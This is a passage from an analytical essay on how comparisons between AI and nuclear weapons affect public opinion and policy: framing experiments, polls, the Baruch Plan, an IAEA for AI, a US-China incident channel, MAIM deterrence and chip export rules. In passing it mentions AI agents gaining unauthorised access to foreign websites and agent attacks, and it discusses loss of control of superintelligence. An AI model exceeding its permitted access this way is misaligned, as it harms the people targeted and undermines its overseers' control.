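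This fits the jump in concern that Pew found, but the same product could have caused both. However, Xian and colleagues classified 24,827 articles about generative AI published worldwide between 2018 and November 2023, and found the tone mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most positive, and those about regulation and security were the least. A newspaper can publish many more warnings and still be positive on balance if it also reports on new products.

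These studies measure tone, topics and talk of danger. None of them counts comparisons with nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from them whether a typical reader sees the comparison in one in ten articles about AI or one in a thousand. They also stop in 2023 or earlier, before the incidents of 2026.

### Beasts and viruses

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how an issue is described, when the facts stay the same. In the best-known experiments on metaphors, published in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were the same. About 75% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the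 "virus" group, who were more likely to suggest reforms such as better schools. This gap was at least as large as the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked what had influenced them, most students pointed to the statistics and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

Other researchers failed to reproduce this effect of a single word on views about crime, so it is weaker evidence that calling AI a bomb might make people want inspectors, or that calling it electricity might make them want power lines. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments with the same story. They added a version without a metaphor, which the original study lacked, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read, and the metaphor made no difference.

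Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that Americans' views on crime had changed since the first experiments, so the old list of remedies no longer separated the two groups well. They found an effect again with updated materials. Their explanation may be right, but an effect that appears only with carefully chosen materials is a weak basis for predicting how people respond when they hear several competing metaphors in a week from politicians they already like or dislike.

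### Racing China

The closest thing to a test of Cold War language about AI is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In one experiment, each person read a nationalist argument about competition with China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, none of these. Everyone then considered two statements. The first said the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made an arms race worse, and the second said it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people mildly agreed with both, and none of the arguments changed the averages much.

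The polls of September 2026 suggest that Americans still want both to beat China and to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also that people want development to slow down. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose that same week, 73% said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A poll that asks only about China will therefore find more support for racing than one that asks people to rank the two goals.

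Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute presented the "better us than China" argument for racing to 1,118 Americans in five different ways, and that the majority rejected it each time. The institute wants stricter rules, so it had an interest in that result. But five wordings give better evidence than one, and the result is consistent with what Reuters and Ipsos found three years later.

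### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Researchers can also ask people for a metaphor instead of giving them one. Maas gathered his 55 analogies mostly from experts and commentators. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from a nationally representative sample of Americans. They sorted the answers into 20 common types, such as tool and thief, then used language models to score each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI sound.

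On average, people's metaphors made AI sound warm and competent. Over the year, scores for humanness rose by 34% and scores for warmth by 41%. This is surprising because most people say in polls that they are worried. Perhaps people who use a chatbot for recipes and letters think of that chatbot when asked for a metaphor, but of the whole industry when asked about society.

The metaphors and scores also accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But this is a correlation. People may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the study can't show that hearing others call it a thief would reduce anyone's trust.

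None of these experiments tested the effect of likening AI to nuclear weapons. Zhang and Dafoe tested arms-race language, and YouGov listed nuclear weapons only as another possible cause of extinction. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim that comparing AI to the bomb frightens the public or persuades it to support controls.

Testing it would not be hard. Researchers could write one paragraph of facts about AI and give it to three groups, adding a comparison with the bomb for one group, a comparison with electricity for another, and nothing for the third. They would then ask about both fear and remedies, because the crime experiments suggest that a metaphor may change which remedy people prefer more than how alarmed they are. The main expense is the number of people. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is:

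people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people expected to agree, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If about half are likely to agree and a difference of 5 percentage points matters, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or 1,600 people. Three groups would need 4,800, several times the size of an ordinary poll but less than half the number Hoes and Gilardi used in the experiments described below.

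### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, DAIR complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The complaint is still common, and Jacobin repeated it in September 2026. The Wire Science adds a motive, arguing that AI companies give up far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already cause. Warning about superintelligence, for example, does not require a company to pay the people whose work it has used.

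According to Mediafax, Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on WIRED's November 2026 panel, said that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. She thinks, for example, that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. This warning is easier to test than a prediction of extinction, but it also concerns something that has not happened yet. The division here may depend on whether engineers can assess a danger, rather than on whether it is present or future.

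If talk of extinction distracts the public, people who hear it should care less about bias, false information and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which stopped them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

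The prediction failed. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The polls are consistent with this. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 Americans consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many say the same about protecting workers.

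The experiments are strong evidence against one form of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about AI's other harms. But people can tell a researcher they are very worried about extinction, bias and their jobs all at once, while legislatures have limited time for hearings, newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a foundation can't spend the same money on research into both superintelligence and housing discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi did not test legislators, editors or donors, and a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of hearing about extinction for several years.

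A better test of the public would make people choose between concerns, as The Argument did when it asked voters for their two top issues. Researchers could show the extinction headlines to half of a sample, then ask everyone to divide 100 hours of a committee's time between fraud, jobs, discrimination and loss of control. To study real legislators, they could count the hearings and bills on each subject before and after a burst of warnings. The spring of 2023 would be a poor test case because ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI harm at once. September 2026 might be a better one, since the warnings came suddenly and no product comparable to ChatGPT reached the public that month.

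Some campaigners now have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction affects people too little to distract them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that it has not mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of the world to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about job loss, damaged relationships and mental health. Their employers want messages that work, so they have a reason to be honest about what fails, but they also have a reason to favour the kind of campaign they sell.

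Their theory fits the voters who expected extinction and ranked other issues higher. But just after Coxon warned about extinction, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. If Congress creates that regulator, how much of its time it spends on fraud and discrimination will be better evidence than any survey of whether warnings about extinction distract from those problems.

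## How has the nuclear comparison shaped policy?

Nobody has yet shown that comparing AI to the bomb changes what the public wants. Its influence on policy is a little easier to trace, because officials and companies leave documents. People have used nuclear history to argue for at least four policies:

- international control, which the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946
- a national race, on the model of the Manhattan Project
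- deterrence, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects
- denial of materials, which for AI mostly means chips.

A government can combine some of these, but it can't hand a technology to an international agency while racing to own it.

Officials often choose a policy for other reasons and then use a comparison to promote it. If the nuclear comparison influenced them, they would have had it in mind before the decision, and the policy should copy features of nuclear policy that its other purposes don't explain. Neither clue is proof, but together they help show whether the comparison shaped the policy or only helped promote it.

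### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 consultants led by Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan written for the State Department and named after the two men who chaired the work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants didn't trust inspections alone. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the agency had treated to make it unsuitable for weapons. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would gain a big advantage.

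Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher on the Soviet Union. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto it in the Security Council. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the Soviet Union had revealed its secrets but before giving up much itself.

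The Soviet Union replied within days with a proposal that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

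Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. The two governments had mistrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch made the veto his central issue, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. Secrecy also left officials badly informed. In January 1946, one group of American military planners assumed that the country had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven.

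An AI treaty would also face the problem of who goes first. If the United States insisted on inspecting Chinese data centres before it slowed its own training runs, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, to be introduced in stages, and methods for finding and monitoring existing AI chips. Stages are sensible, but the Baruch Plan also had them, and their order helped make it unacceptable.

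The consultants also hoped that adding a different form of uranium or plutonium would make reactor fuel useless for bombs, though they admitted that a determined country might reverse the process. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. An AI treaty that depended on a future device for detecting forbidden training runs would run a similar risk.

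AI looks harder to control than the bomb in one respect. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, more of them add little, so it can accept a limit without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Their history is better evidence of how negotiations go wrong than of how likely they are to fail, because it covers a single case.

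### An IAEA for AI

The best-known modern proposal for international control is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It cited nuclear energy as a technology so risky that people can't just react to problems as they arise, and predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Tracking computing power and electricity use might make this workable. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

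This agency would be much stronger than the real IAEA, which can't order a country to close a reactor. It would also need to depart from the IAEA model on inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect every country except the leaders in AI, which are the ones building frontier models.

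Critics have raised several other objections:

- *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. It adds that organisations like the UN are poorly suited to the direct participation of private companies, and often oppose it.
- Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* recalls that North Korea left the agency in 1994, and that in 2019 its head complained of budget cuts and difficulty keeping up with inspections.
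- *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The North Korean case is a weaker objection to inspections than it sounds, because the inspectors did give a warning. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but the inspectors had no way to make the country stop. An AI inspectorate might be as good at detection, but its warnings would help only if governments still had time to act on them.

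A more serious objection is that a government that gave up the most capable AI would have nothing comparable to fall back on. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the precedent Joy admired, the United States still had its nuclear arsenal. Because of this objection, the same study also considers an international monopoly, in which countries would develop advanced AI together instead of each giving it up. Oppenheimer's group wanted something similar in 1946.

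The comparison shaped OpenAI's proposal, which took both an institution and a rationale from nuclear history. It also helped the proposal get attention, much as Hatz says it helps ambitious proposals generally. The UN Secretary-General supported an agency like the IAEA within weeks. But in 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which can carry out inspections. By then Altman was telling American senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Campaigners still promote the original idea. Rufo Guerreschi leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which lobbies people who might influence President Trump and says it has learned from the 1946 plan's failure.

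OpenAI had suggested that companies could begin voluntarily, before any country or agency required them to. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks a little like that first step. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors and board committees are also ordinary features of company law, so the nuclear comparison isn't needed to explain why the accord includes them.

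### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The closest governments have come to international control of AI is an agreement between the US and China to warn each other. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. At their next summit, in September, they added a channel for reporting incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments published slightly different texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American version about "SI", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and a Chinese version about "AI".

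The headline of that article calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style". The United States and the Soviet Union set up the original hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, in 1963 because messages had taken dangerously long to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each side knew what its own forces were doing and needed a quick way to tell the other.

An AI incident may start at a company without its government knowing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's websites would probably be one reason to use the channel. But first, he said, both governments would have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. A hotline would not have made OpenAI warn Australia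 sooner about the Medicare breach.

Others VOA spoke to expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard to agree on limits.

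On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 promise, which TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes as keeping humans in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

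Nuclear weapons influenced this policy, but hardly by analogy. The 2024 promise was about actual warheads, and the two governments then seem to have extended it to other military uses of AI. It is less clear that nuclear weapons influenced the incident channel. The channel resembles the hotline of 1963, but airlines, health ministries and central banks also have ways to warn their foreign counterparts, and the recent attacks by AI agents were reason enough to want one.

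### A second Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to make the United States the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Under its plan, Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority.

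Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, took up the comparison early in 2025. On a visit to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, he said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". His department then offered federal land for data centres, including a site at Oak Ridge. It now also runs the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists and companies access to AI tools built on the government's data and supercomputers.

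This programme has little in common with its namesake. The Manhattan Project was secret, had one goal and answered to an army general. The government paid for it because private investors would not have. AI was already attracting large private investment before Wright's speech, and the companies developing it compete with one another and sell their products to the public. Trump had also made American dominance in AI official policy in his first week back in office, some weeks before the trip to Oak Ridge. The commission's recommendation had come earlier, so it may have had some effect. But the comparison seems mostly rhetorical here, because a government that wanted more data centres and faster science would have done much the same without it.

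The nuclear comparison could still do harm by making people overestimate what a winner gets. The United States won the race to build the bomb, but its monopoly lasted four years. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began by taking a hard line with the Soviet Union and became more willing to cooperate when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. Most American officials assumed the Soviet Union would take many years to catch up. The public believed in an "atomic secret" that spies might steal, though scientists kept explaining that the basic physics had already been published.

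Supporters of an AI race can answer that superintelligence would be different, because the first such system could improve itself and extend its owner's lead. They may be right, but this is Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, and the Manhattan Project provides no evidence for it. If the bomb is the precedent, winning the race brings a short advantage followed by a long arms race. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, while the Soviet Union built its own arsenal.

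### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw a third lesson from nuclear history, and they use it to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement on AI Risk. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They expect a rival to sabotage any open bid for superintelligence, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument has four steps:

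1. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everybody would be in danger.
2. Its rivals therefore can't afford to let it finish.
3. They have the means to stop it, from spying and cyberattacks to bombing data centres and power stations.
4. Each country knows this, so none tries to get superintelligence on its own.

The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but the two arrangements work differently:

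| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| How sure the responder can be | Almost certain once bombs have exploded | It has to guess from spying and satellite pictures |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Damages computers and power supplies |
| What happens next | Probably nothing worth fighting over | The rival repairs the damage and can try again |
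| Why the threat is believable | Enough weapons would survive to strike back | Large data centres are fragile and hard to hide |

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the response proposed under MAIM as "preventive sabotage". Prevention is a problem because a country has to act on a guess, before the event it fears has happened, whereas under mutual assured destruction it responds only after it has been attacked.

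A little arithmetic shows why that matters. A government that weighs only costs and benefits would attack if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival is about to succeed, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss if it succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Suppose L is 100, s is one half and C is 20. The government should attack once it thinks p is above 40%. Now suppose that the rival's own engineers put p at 20%. They feel safe to continue, but foreign spies who have seen only the new buildings and power lines put it at 50%. The attack comes as a complete surprise to the country that suffers it. (The numbers are invented, but any others would leave room for the same mistake.)

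*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a related complaint using game theory. It claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, and that uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The first claim is too strong. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one such equilibrium, if players can choose at random. But the equilibrium might be one in which countries sometimes bomb each other's data centres by mistake, so the concern about miscalculation is still justified.

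Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. In their view, the threats will come anyway, and governments can only try to make them more stable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

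Governments have sometimes used force to stop a rival's weapons program, but they didn't in the two most relevant nuclear cases. Some Americans called for an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the government let the Soviet program go ahead. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A defender of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) can reply that superintelligence would be more threatening than a few bombs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims so that readers can examine each one. The claim that governments would use force seems to me the weakest.

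Sabotage of nuclear programmes is a better precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction. Israel's 1981 air strike only drove Iraq's programme into secrecy. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Such attacks can delay a programme, but countries have to keep repeating them, and the target learns to hide its work better. MAIM therefore sounds much less stable than its name suggests.

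The comparison certainly shaped MAIM, which takes its name and structure from Cold War strategy. No government has publicly adopted the proposal. If it ever influenced policy, it would probably be through the measures meant to stabilise it, such as agreeing in advance which projects count as threatening. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing might also help a little by giving each side a way to explain something that looks alarming from outside.

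### Keeping chips from China

The fourth policy also goes back to the 1940s. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need 20 years to build a bomb. Two of the government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, disagreed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bush and Conant warned in September 1944 that the United States couldn't monopolise the raw materials, and that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and tested its bomb in August 1949, almost five years after the warning.

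The scarce material for AI is advanced chips. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022. Its official reasons concerned military uses, including China's development of weapons of mass destruction, so the policy did not depend on believing that AI itself was like a bomb. The Biden administration's much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 it loosened the restrictions on China, allowing conditional, case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best.

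About a week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the decision crazy and said it was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The Boeing remark was a response to the argument that America gains when the world depends on American chips. He also made a more ordinary argument, that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and would throw that lead away by selling them, but it attracted less attention.

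Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the nuclear comparison when it came up in April and May. He argued mainly that China could get enough computing power without Nvidia, so a ban would lose American sales and encourage Chinese competitors without stopping anyone. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, notes that Huang had repeatedly said selling more chips in China would benefit the United States.

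One of the two arguments between Amodei and Huang was about whether a chip is like a weapon, and Huang had the stronger case. A chip by itself hurts nobody, and most of its uses are harmless. A uranium centrifuge would be a closer nuclear comparison. Amodei's choice of North Korea also makes the sale sound more menacing for reasons unrelated to chips. China is already a nuclear power, and it trades heavily with the United States.

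The other argument was about whether China can make or obtain enough chips. A ban achieves nothing if China can get all the chips it needs and slows China down if it can't, whether AI is as dangerous as the bomb or only as important as a better radar. This argument is therefore the more useful one for judging whether the policy works.

The evidence suggests that China can't make enough AI chips but has been finding other ways to get computing power. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia, by comparison, sells millions. The official was defending his own policy, and the figure is now old, but Chinese companies have behaved as if they were short of chips, renting computing power from data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. Singh reports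 an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On those figures, cutting off all the rented computing power would reduce China's total by a quarter in 2026 and a third in 2027, a real loss but hardly a crippling one. Smuggled chips may add to China's total. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, Huang's supporters can argue that chips reach China despite the ban, and Amodei's can argue that Chinese companies wouldn't go to such trouble if their own chips were good enough.

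Both men also had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would have used the chips. So independent figures are better evidence here than either man's claims.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of computing power, which took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the figures it works with. One Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750.

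This limit resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, but chips, unlike plutonium, can be used from another country. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia by moving only data, so the rule covers customers as well as chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier must check who owns the data centre's customers, and that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by renting a little computing power in several places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to restricted companies.

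The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. American companies there are exempt if they file reports. The rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule as well. In December the new rule was in force but not yet final. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until about mid-February, to get a licence.

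Amodei's comparison doesn't seem to have had much to do with the new export rule. He made the remark in January, the government did not reverse the H200 decision in response, and the rule came ten months later. There were more immediate causes. Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to think secrets were compromised. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that the administration had been trying to close loopholes in the chip rules since the resignation. Bessent had also complained about slow progress at the Commerce Department, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that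 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

Nuclear history may have influenced policy earlier and less visibly, through the researchers who argued that governments should control AI by controlling its physical ingredients. That would be hard to prove, because the United States restricted computer exports to communist countries throughout the Cold War and could have based the same policy on that precedent.

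China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures. On the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi held hands and promised stable relations, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States could let China have Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He does not appear to think of chips as anything like nuclear weapons, since Amodei's comparison, taken literally, would rule out selling older chips too.
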